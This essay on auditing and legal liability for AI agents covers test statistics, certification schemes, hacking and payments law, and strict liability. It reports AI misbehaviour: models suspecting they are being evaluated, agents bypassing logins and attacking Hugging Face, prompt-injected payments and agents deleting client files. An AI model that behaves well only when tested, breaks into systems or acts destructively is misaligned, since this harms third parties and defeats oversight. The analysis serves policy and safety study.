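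### Why 30,000 clean runs

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the agent pays the wrong account less than once in 10,000 invoices. For a wholesaler with 40 invoices a day, that rate is about one mistake in a working year.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor needs enough runs that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

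0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The number of failure-free runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the maximum failure rate claimed. If one run fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

Good agents would often fail this test too. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs is twice as safe as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail only about once in 600,000 runs. A regulator that required a clean record would therefore be applying a much stricter standard than the one in its rules.

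Creating 30,000 different invoices that resemble the ones the agent will receive is much harder than running the tests. If each run takes five minutes, a laboratory running a hundred copies at once can finish in 25 hours.

The calculation fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the laboratory writes 30 invoices and tests the agent on each one 1,000 times. If the agent's success depends almost entirely on the invoice, the laboratory has effectively made 30 observations. Thirty clean results support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

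Gray Swan's figures show the same effect. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, because some situations were much easier to exploit than others. The testers therefore learned less from another attempt at the same situation than they would have from an attempt at a new one.

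Even a test on 30,000 varied invoices measures only the agent's failure rate on invoices of that kind. A fraudster will look for an invoice that fools the agent, then send it to every business using that agent. Auditors should therefore report the failure rate for ordinary work separately from the results of deliberate attacks, rather than average the two.

### Examining an incident

After a loss, the auditor has to explain a single event, using the operator's log, the bank's own record of the payment and the developer's record of which model version was running. Any disagreement between the three may be her most useful clue. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports a warning from the cyber-security agencies of the UK and four allied countries that it may be harder to identify and explain when and how an agent has gone wrong.

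After a loss, it is fairer to test whether the investigator can trace a payment back to the instruction, the documents the agent read and the person who approved it than to fail the operator for the loss alone. A careful operator can suffer a loss, and an operator that expects to fail after every loss has a reason to hide small ones. The credit business in the finance study would have failed the tracing test at first, despite having logs.

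Investigators also need powers over people who did nothing wrong. The wholesaler cannot make the developer keep an old model available for rerunning the agent, but a law could require the developer to keep each version for, say, a year after withdrawing it. Otherwise, an investigation depends on the goodwill of a company that may be at fault.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent could pass all 30,000 runs and still be dangerous if it behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic said the model's frequent suspicion made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

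Suspicion greatly reduces what a clean result can support, even though it doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently without it. If 96% of the 30,000 runs raised the same suspicion, the other 1,200 would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 400. Even that assumes the testers can tell which runs were free of suspicion, and a model's suspicion may not be visible.

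Testers can respond by making trials more realistic, for example by replaying a month of the wholesaler's real emails on a copy of its accounting system. They can also sample the agent's live work, but this catches some failures only after they have done damage, so it suits actions the operator can reverse. For payments, the best response is to rely less on the agent's behaviour, for example by having the bank reject payments above £500, which works whether or not the agent suspects a test.

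### Updates after the audit, and auditors who need the work

Updates complicate audits as much as they do licences, because a certificate issued in March may describe a model that the developer replaced in April. The usual proposal is to tie the certificate to a model version and repeat the tests when the version changes. A large supplier could run 25 hours of automated tests for every release, but a furniture wholesaler couldn't. Thousands of wholesalers using the same product would also duplicate each other's work.

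It would make more sense for suppliers to pay for behaviour tests and for operators to pay for audits of their own controls. Those controls need repeated checks too, because an employee can widen an agent's permissions in a minute and a policy document can go out of date even if nobody edits it. Software could compare the agent's permissions with an approved list every night, leaving the auditor to check that the comparison works and that someone acts on the alerts.

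Auditors have a conflict of interest if the firms they audit choose and pay them, because auditors known for issuing failing results will lose clients. This has long been a problem in other industries. The best remedy is for the regulator to choose the auditor and the operator to pay. Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which set cyber-security duties for essential services such as electricity and water, already come close to this. They let a regulator inspect an operator itself, appoint an inspector, or make the operator hire one the regulator has approved, and the regulator can require the operator to cover the cost. A regulator could also have a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits to help catch lenient auditors.

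Auditors who need the developer's permission to see the evidence aren't independent, however they are paid. METR, for example, took no fee for its work on the Hugging Face attack but relied on OpenAI for access. A legal right to the records would help such auditors more than changing who pays them.

### What a certificate should earn

An agent that passes the audit might get only a badge, but Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that certification should give it a protected right to use its owner's account. They consider a user, the firm that provides her agent, and a platform where she has an account, and ask who should decide whether the agent may use that account.

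The proposed "delegation right" belongs to the user, who can revoke it. The agent acts as her representative, not as a new account holder, and can do only what she could already do by hand. The right wouldn't protect an agent that ignored a revocation or got around security systems, so Andrew's agent would have lost its protection once it exploited the flaw in the gym's software.

Zhang and Xu compare three regimes:

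- Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent. This helps it to protect security and privacy, but it can also wait until the user and the agent's provider have invested in making the agent work there, then threaten to block it unless they give up much of the benefit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Expecting it, the two invest too little.
- Under user control, the platform has to accept any agent the user authorises. The hold-up problem shrinks, but the provider has too little reason to prevent harm that falls on the platform or other people.
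- Under certified delegation, an agent that meets a risk standard gets protected access, and the platform can refuse one that doesn't.

The standard covers explicit authorisation, revocability, auditability, compliance with rate limits (caps on how many requests an agent sends in a given time), data minimisation (using only the data the task requires) and measures to reduce risk. An auditor can check most of these by examining controls, without predicting how the model will behave in every situation. But a model that stays within rate limits and keeps good records can still pay the wrong supplier, so much of the protection depends on the measures to reduce risk.

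A simplified example with invented figures shows why the level of the standard matters. Suppose a provider could spend £50,000 adapting its agent to a shopping platform, which would create £120,000 of value shared by the user, the provider and the platform. Zhang and Xu divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it contributes over every order in which the three could join the deal. If the platform can veto the agent, all three parties are essential and each gets £40,000. If the user and the provider could create the whole £120,000 without the platform's consent, they get £60,000 each. The agent would also cause £30,000 of expected harm to outsiders, which an £8,000 safeguard would prevent.

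| Rule | Provider's gain or loss | What the provider does | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | £40,000 − £50,000 = −£10,000 | Doesn't build the agent | £0 |
| User control | £60,000 − £50,000 = £10,000 | Builds it without the safeguard | £40,000 |
| Certification that requires the safeguard | £60,000 − £58,000 = £2,000 | Builds it with the safeguard | £62,000 |
| Certification that requires £15,000 of precautions | £60,000 − £65,000 = −£5,000 | Doesn't build the agent | £0 |

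If the standard is too high, no agent qualifies and the result is the same as under platform control. If it is so low that the provider can pass without the safeguard, the result is the same as under user control, except that the harmful agent is now certified. In this example, setting the standard too high is the costlier mistake, but setting it too low would be much worse if the expected harm were £200,000 instead of £30,000. Zhang and Xu likewise find no regime that is best everywhere. Platform control does better where privacy, identity or harm to outsiders matters most, and user control does better where most of the value comes from the user and the agent.

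The simulations illustrate the argument but don't estimate the effects on any real platform. In practice, the model's weakest assumption is that a certifier can verify an agent's risk. One modest claim requires 30,000 clean runs, and models can detect signs that they are being tested, so a certificate will often be based on a guess about the risk. That seems acceptable for an agent that compares prices, but the platform should probably keep its right to refuse an agent with unrestricted access to a bank account until the evidence is better.

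### Britain's planned inspection powers

The UK government is seeking powers that would cover all three kinds of audit, though mainly for the companies that build models. Its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, introduced in Parliament on 12 November 2025, would extend the 2018 NIS Regulations. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and stop them happening again.

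In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the new clause as much broader. She writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on companies that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. Even on this reading, the clause would not cover the furniture wholesaler, because its invoicing is not an essential service, and an audit of the developer would not reveal that the wholesaler had given its agent the bookkeeper's password.

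Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Monday 26 October as probably the only real chance to examine it. She also fears that regulation will delay British access to the best models, which companies need to find and fix security flaws. She cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those delays predate the clause, so they can't measure its effect, but they suggest that developers sometimes respond to rules by keeping a product out of a market. Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the effect of such broad powers depends heavily on the details.

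Most of those details are still to come. Telecompaper reported that the government plans secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. The government also proposes to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. An inspector's report on a leading model could contain instructions for breaking into the systems that use it, so the rules on access to these reports will need as much care as the rules requiring them.

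## Who is liable now when an agent misuses a password, a payment or a file?

No country has a general law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so courts apply older laws on hacking, payments, contracts and carelessness. The agent itself cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor or victim has to find someone behind it and prove whatever the law requires, which sometimes includes what that person knew or intended. The outcome depends heavily on whether the agent entered a stranger's system, paid the wrong person or deleted a client's files.

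### An agent enters someone else's system

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's invoice agent needs to confirm an order on a supplier's website. The site refuses it access, so the agent uses a flaw to get past the login and reads other customers' orders. Nobody at the wholesaler told it to do this. The supplier spends £20,000 investigating.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. Some of its other offences cover damage the intruder caused recklessly or even by accident, but the break-in itself must still be intentional. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, but the wholesaler's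 owner knew nothing about the break-in.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cyber-security unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't rely on the current CFAA for hacks like these. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee intentionally committed in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and no court appears to have found that one had criminal intent.

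The lawyer Elimu Kajunju made the best case for prosecution to Johnson. He argued that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. The argument is much stronger against OpenAI than against a furniture wholesaler. Even for OpenAI, though, knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that one is breaking into Hugging Face's. The general knowledge looks more like recklessness, which isn't enough to convict for the break-in itself.

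British and EU law have much the same difficulty. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act was unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right. It also makes a company liable if poor supervision by its managers allowed someone under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit. This rule would suit AI agents well if it did not require the offender to be a person.

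The supplier could sue instead. The CFAA allows civil claims, usually for losses of at least $5,000, but only against someone who has violated the Act, so the supplier would also have to show intent. The Act also bars claims under it for negligently designed software, which protects developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested amending the Act so that victims could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack.

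That leaves negligence, for which the supplier would have to show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, that a careful business would have acted differently, and that this would have prevented the break-in. The supplier would have a fair argument if the wholesaler had seen the agent probing logins the week before and done nothing, but a poor one if the wholesaler had bought a reputable product and set sensible limits. English and American courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, so even a careless wholesaler might not have to pay.

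The supplier's customers may have a better claim than the supplier if the orders contained personal data. Data protection law in the UK and the EU lets people claim compensation when an organisation handles their data unlawfully. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a human would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The agent cannot be a defendant, and the people behind it didn't intend the break-in. If they also took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails too, and the supplier is left with the £20,000 bill.

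Not every rogue agent falls into this gap. Hugging Face could point to the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the attack as evidence of negligence. Ohm said at the Senate hearing that the Federal Trade Commission could also use its powers against unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that California's attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 30 September, but that nobody had brought criminal charges by mid-October.

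### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that operators and developers could both face criminal and civil liability when an agent hacks something.

According to Mills' summary, the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The meaning of "recklessly" is unclear here because software has no state of mind. A court might instead ask whether the operator was reckless, which in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. That reading would fit Hawley's earlier description of the bill, reported by Roll Call, as making users liable for reckless deployment. Under that test, an operator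 that saw its agent attacking a login page and let it continue would be reckless, while one that had never thought about the danger would only be careless.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, summarises the test differently, saying the operator has to know that its agent will recklessly cause the damage. If that is correct, prosecutors would need to prove almost as much as they do now, and the bill would change little for operators. The report also says that the US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could both bring cases.

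The test for holding a developer liable is easier to meet. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. The leading developers measure their models' hacking ability and publish results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. They would argue about what counts as reasonable. A court might ask whether the developer isolated its tests properly, monitored the agents and stopped them quickly.

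Both tests depend on fault, so neither is strict liability. Under the bill, an operator that wasn't reckless and a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, even if their agent had shut down a hospital. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would be stricter on developers. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would let third parties sue them more easily, and Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would be no defence.

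The bill would have the most effect in cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which one company was both developer and operator and had weakened the safeguards itself. It would probably not help the supplier in the example, because the wholesaler wasn't reckless and the developer may have done enough to avoid liability. It also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that logs in to its owner's bank with a valid password and pays the wrong person.

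### An agent pays the wrong person

When an agent sends money by mistake, the payer can first ask the recipient to return it. In the US, the UK and EU countries, the recipient generally has to do so, whether or not anyone was careless, though courts may excuse one who spent the money in good faith. The payer is much more likely to recover the money from an honest stranger than from a fraudster who has already emptied the account.

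The next possibility is the bank, which usually has to refund a payment only if the customer didn't authorise it. A customer who has given an agent her banking password may therefore find it hard to get a refund.

In the United States, Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, sets the rules for consumers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. If a thief steals her card or password and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. But if she gave someone the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission. She is fully liable for those transfers, even if the person goes beyond what she allowed, like the relative or co-worker in the official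 commentary's example.

Suppose a bank customer gives an agent her password and tells it to spend no more than $100 on groceries, and it spends $900. The bank will argue that she is in the same position as someone who lent her card to a co-worker. She could reply that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so its exclusion for transfers made by a person she gave access to cannot apply to software. The bank can then argue that the agent is her tool, so she made the transfer herself, or that she gave her password to the company that supplies the agent, which is an organisation. She probably pays under either argument, although no court appears to have settled the point. Telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission protects her only against later transfers.

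A credit card might not protect the user either. American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

British customers are in a better position. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. Normally, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, and the customer bears no more than £35 of the loss. If she denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove she authorised it.

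The bank still has two good arguments. It can argue that she consented to the agent's payments by giving it her password or, failing that, that she broke her duty to keep the password safe. A customer who breaks that duty deliberately or through gross negligence can lose the whole amount, unless the bank failed to make the identity checks the regulations required. Her position is safer if the agent works through a licensed payment firm, because her bank must refund an unauthorised payment first and then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The EU rules have the same structure, with a limit of €50 instead of £35.

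A separate rule covers mistakes in account numbers. A British bank that pays the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly, even if the name did not match the account. It must still make reasonable efforts to get the money back. If that fails, it must give the customer the information she needs to claim against the recipient.

Britain also has a refund scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into authorising a transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, minus an excess of up to £100. The scheme is designed for cases where the fraudster deceives the customer. In a prompt injection, the fraudster deceives only the customer's agent, and the customer may not know about the payment. A sensible regulator would probably treat the two cases alike, but a bank could argue that the customer was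 not deceived.

| What went wrong | American consumer | British consumer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the password from the agent's software and used it himself | The bank refunds all but $50 if she reports it in time | The bank refunds all but £35, unless she was grossly negligent or deliberately broke the rules on passwords |
| The agent spent more than she allowed | She probably bears the loss | Unsettled, and depends on what she consented to |
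| The agent entered the wrong account number | She probably has to recover the money from the recipient | The same, but the bank must try to help |
| Planted text made the agent pay a fraudster | Unsettled, because the fraudster never had her password | Unsettled, because the fraudster never deceived her |

Businesses get less protection than consumers. In America, Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts. Under the commercial code that the states have adopted, a business can be liable even for a payment it never authorised if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed. The business can avoid liability by proving that whoever made the payment didn't gain access through its staff, its systems or any source it controlled, but it can hardly prove that if its own agent sent the money. In Britain, a bank can contract out of several of the protections if the customer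 has ten or more staff. A business therefore has good reason to read its bank's terms before it gives an agent a password.

### An agent deletes a client's files

Suppose the wholesaler hires a bookkeeping firm, and the firm's agent deletes two years of accounts. Prosecution is very unlikely, because the firm had permission to use the system and nobody meant to destroy anything. The wholesaler's best claim is under its contract with the firm. The main difference between a client and a stranger whose system an agent has entered is that the stranger has no such contract.

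Under English law, a contract for business services includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. American courts usually apply a similar standard, through either contract or negligence. The evidence would concern the firm's precautions, such as whether it tested its backups and required a person to approve deletions. Replit's failure to keep a customer's live data away from its coding agent is the kind of fact that would help a client. If the firm had promised to keep daily backups and didn't, the wholesaler would only have to prove the broken promise, however careful the firm had been otherwise.

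The contract may also limit what the wholesaler can recover. If it caps damages at a year's fees of £6,000 and rebuilding the accounts costs £40,000, the wholesaler could be £34,000 short. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a firm's standard terms. American courts more often uphold caps between businesses. The software supplier's and developer's terms usually contain caps too, so the bookkeeping firm may be unable to pass on the whole loss. An operator that agrees to a high cap with its customers and a low one with its suppliers can end up paying for a fault in someone else's model.

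Private individuals in Britain have a separate right under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. If digital content from a trader damages their other files, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, they can require the trader to repair it or compensate them.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that cases like these don't require a new system of law. He compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI's mistake to the same difficulty in medical negligence cases, where courts often have to decide whether a patient would have recovered anyway. He also distinguishes victims who chose to use an AI from those who had no say, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know an AI is involved. His argument is convincing for the wholesaler, which could have asked for better terms or refused to give an agent access to its accounts. It is less convincing for the supplier whose website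 the agent entered, because it never had that choice.

### California bars one excuse

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers developers, software suppliers and operators, so an operator whose agent deleted accounts can no longer use the defence that the agent decided to do so by itself.

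AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops a defendant from using "the agent did it" as a defence. Mills gives the date as January 2027 and describes the law as assigning liability to the deploying firm, but the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other claim. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The bookkeeping firm couldn't blame the agent, but it could say that it had tested its backups and that a fault in the developer's update disabled them.

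AB 316 may change fewer results than its supporters hope, because courts were already sceptical of defendants who blamed the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger. The law spares plaintiffs from arguing the point each time, but a defendant can still win by showing that it took reasonable care, which is the gap Weil describes.

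### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to liability without fault. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that the directive will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

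A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how people could be expected to use the product, whether it can learn after sale and whether it meets cyber-security requirements. Software isn't defective merely because a better version exists. An agent that obeyed a crude prompt injection might well be defective if its supplier had advertised it as safe for reading email. A court would have more trouble with an attack that fools every agent on sale, since it is unclear what safety people are entitled to expect when no supplier can prevent the attack.

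Proving a defect in an AI model could be very expensive, so the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The directive applies to manufacturers, including the company that sells the agent under its own name and the maker of a defective component, which could be the model's developer. Importers can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. An operator that only sets permissions and connects accounts is not a manufacturer, but an operator that substantially modifies the product can become one. The directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

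The directive also excludes most of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The wholesaler can't claim for its accounts, because it is a company and used the data for business. The supplier can't claim for its £20,000 investigation. A consumer whose agent paid a fraudster can't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. An unreleased model that a developer tests internally may also fall outside the directive.

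The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped some of these victims by making fault-based claims easier to prove against both operators and developers. In some circumstances, a court could have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The supplier would still have had to show that the wholesaler was at fault, but not exactly how that fault led the agent to break in.

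The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but this year's incidents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets authorities investigate and fine companies, which may prevent some harm, but the fines don't compensate those harmed.

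### Can existing law do the job?

The Trump administration also prefers existing law, but it relies on private lawsuits more than on regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the surest route to safe AI is to make its creators "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that liability laws work better than new rules. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm their models had caused.

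There is a good argument for this approach because regulators have to guess which precautions will matter, while the threat of damages gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Courts can also act while Congress is deadlocked. But Bessent's policy would work only if the law were as his statement describes, and American law isn't like that yet. The experts Stanciuc cites point out that the hacking law requires intent and that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay.

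Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but there is no agreed standard yet for reasonable safety practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

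Fault may be easier to prove than it seems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. By the same reasoning, it might infer fault when an agent deletes every file in a client's account. The inference is much weaker when an agent pays a convincing fake invoice, because a careful bookkeeper might have paid it too.

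The UK's digital regulators emphasised operators' responsibility for their agents in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. Firms can learn from such a statement where regulators will look first when something goes wrong. It cannot give a victim a new right to sue, so the supplier in the example would still have to prove negligence.

The threat of a lawsuit is also weakest for small losses, which are the ones agents are most likely to cause. A company that loses £20 million can afford lawyers and experts to examine the logs. But if an agent misdirects £4,800, the operator knows that the experts could easily cost the victim more than the payment.

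## What would strict liability for operators change?

Under strict liability, victims would have to show only that the agent caused their loss, not that the operator was careless. In a dispute over £4,800, for example, that would remove much of the need for experts. Strict liability would also make careful operators pay for harm that negligence law leaves with victims, so it could change how much they use their agents as well as how they use them.

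Strict liability matters when an operator's agent harms someone else. If the wholesaler's agent sends the wholesaler's own money to a fraudster, the wholesaler is both operator and victim, and bears the loss with or without strict liability.

### Care and the amount of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) treats how carefully someone acts and how much they do as separate choices. In one of its examples, a taxi driver who takes proper care doesn't have to pay for the injuries he still causes to pedestrians under a negligence rule. Fares therefore leave out the cost of those injuries, so passengers take too many rides and taxis injure too many people. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected injuries, and demand for rides falls. Both rules encourage careful driving, but only strict liability gives the driver a reason to consider whether a trip is worth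 its risk.

The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose an American furniture wholesaler uses one to email suppliers, and 1 email in 10,000 discloses a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, which costs the supplier $5,000. The wholesaler can add a confirmation step, in which an employee spends a few seconds checking the recipient. This step costs $0.10 per email and cuts the risk to 1 in 50,000.

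| Cost per email | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | $0 | $0.10 |
| Expected harm to suppliers | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Total cost to society | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| What the wholesaler bears under negligence | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| What the wholesaler bears under strict liability | $0.50 | $0.20 |

The step prevents $0.40 of harm for $0.10, so a court should find the wholesaler negligent if it leaves the step out. The wholesaler will add the step under either negligence or strict liability. The suppliers bear the remaining $0.10 of expected harm under negligence, while the wholesaler bears it under strict liability.

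Now suppose an email is worth $0.15 to the wholesaler. Under negligence, the wholesaler gains $0.05 by sending it, but society loses $0.05 because the full cost is $0.20. If the wholesaler sends a million such emails, it makes $50,000 and its suppliers suffer about 20 disclosures costing $100,000 in total. Under strict liability, it wouldn't send them. More generally, operators would run tasks worth between $0.10 and $0.20 only under negligence, at a net loss to society.

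This band probably matters more for agents than for taxis, because much of the appeal of agents is that they can do jobs too small to pay a human for. An agent can, for example, write thousands of emails a day that are worth $0.15 each.

Strict liability can also encourage precautions that courts don't see. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an ageing crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because an injured person would struggle to prove that it clearly needed replacing. Under strict liability, the firm would compare the price of a new crane with the cost of the accidents it would prevent. The wholesaler might know of a software check that would cost $0.02 per email and halve the remaining risk, reducing expected harm by $0.05. A court might never hear of the check, but a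 strictly liable wholesaler would add it and bring its total cost down to $0.17 per email.

Negligence liability can discourage an operator from looking for dangers, because a worrying test result could become evidence against it. A commenter makes this argument under *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The argument is a good one when, as here, a technology has no settled safety standards. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm whether or not it ran the test, so it no longer has this reason to avoid testing.

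### Where the numbers can mislead

The example assumes that every victim discovers the loss and gets paid, but a supplier may never learn that a competitor has seen its prices. If only one disclosure in ten leads to payment, the wholesaler expects to pay $0.05 per email without the confirmation step and $0.01 with it. The step would cost $0.10 to save $0.04, so the wholesaler would drop it even under strict liability. The step pays for itself only if victims recover in at least a quarter of cases. Strict liability therefore depends on identity checks and logs that connect an agent to its operator.

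Victims can also take steps to prevent harm. The supplier, for example, could keep its most sensitive prices out of ordinary emails. Courts can encourage such care by letting the wholesaler argue that the supplier was careless. But Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and each side's care can give both sides the right incentives about how much activity to engage in, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better choice when limiting the operator's activity matters more than limiting the victim's, which seems true when the victim never chose to deal with an agent.

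The case for strict liability is weaker when the victim is a customer. If a bookkeeping firm's clients understand the risk that its agent will delete their files, they will treat that risk as part of the price, and a negligence rule gives the right result. But few clients could estimate how often an agent deletes files, and if they underestimate the risk, they will buy too much of the service. Strict liability corrects this because the firm's price then includes the expected losses.

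Strict liability can also discourage useful work if much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. An agent that finds security flaws in free software might help millions of users and earn its operator nothing. An operator that must pay for every accident but earns nothing from those benefits could stop the work even when it does more good than harm.

### Does running an agent resemble blasting?

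American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI programs probably meet strict liability's standard of danger. He has in mind a company that loses control of software it was supposed to keep in a sandbox. He says such a case would be stronger because AI companies have described extraordinary risks, as Anthropic did when it filed to sell shares to the public. He sees common usage as an obstacle, but a smaller one for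 a rogue system that isn't available to most people.

OpenAI's test agents might therefore count as uncommon, but the wholesaler's invoice agent would not, because businesses everywhere use similar agents and Meta's Muse alone has millions of users. Courts also interpret "common" broadly. Shavell lists operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks among the activities that courts have found common, though courts have disagreed about some activities. Even a single company's activity can count as common if its effects are widespread, as with a gas company's pipes.

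The requirement of physical harm is an even larger obstacle. A misdirected payment or a leaked price list doesn't injure anyone or damage tangible property, and neither did the attack on Hugging Face. Desai's argument would work much better for an agent that caused an explosion at a chemical plant than for any of the incidents so far.

Shavell would abolish the common-usage test. He argues that an activity dangerous enough to justify strict liability when one person does it doesn't become safer when a thousand people do. He traces the test to the first *Restatement* in 1938, whose advisers seem to have invented it, and no other country appears to use it.

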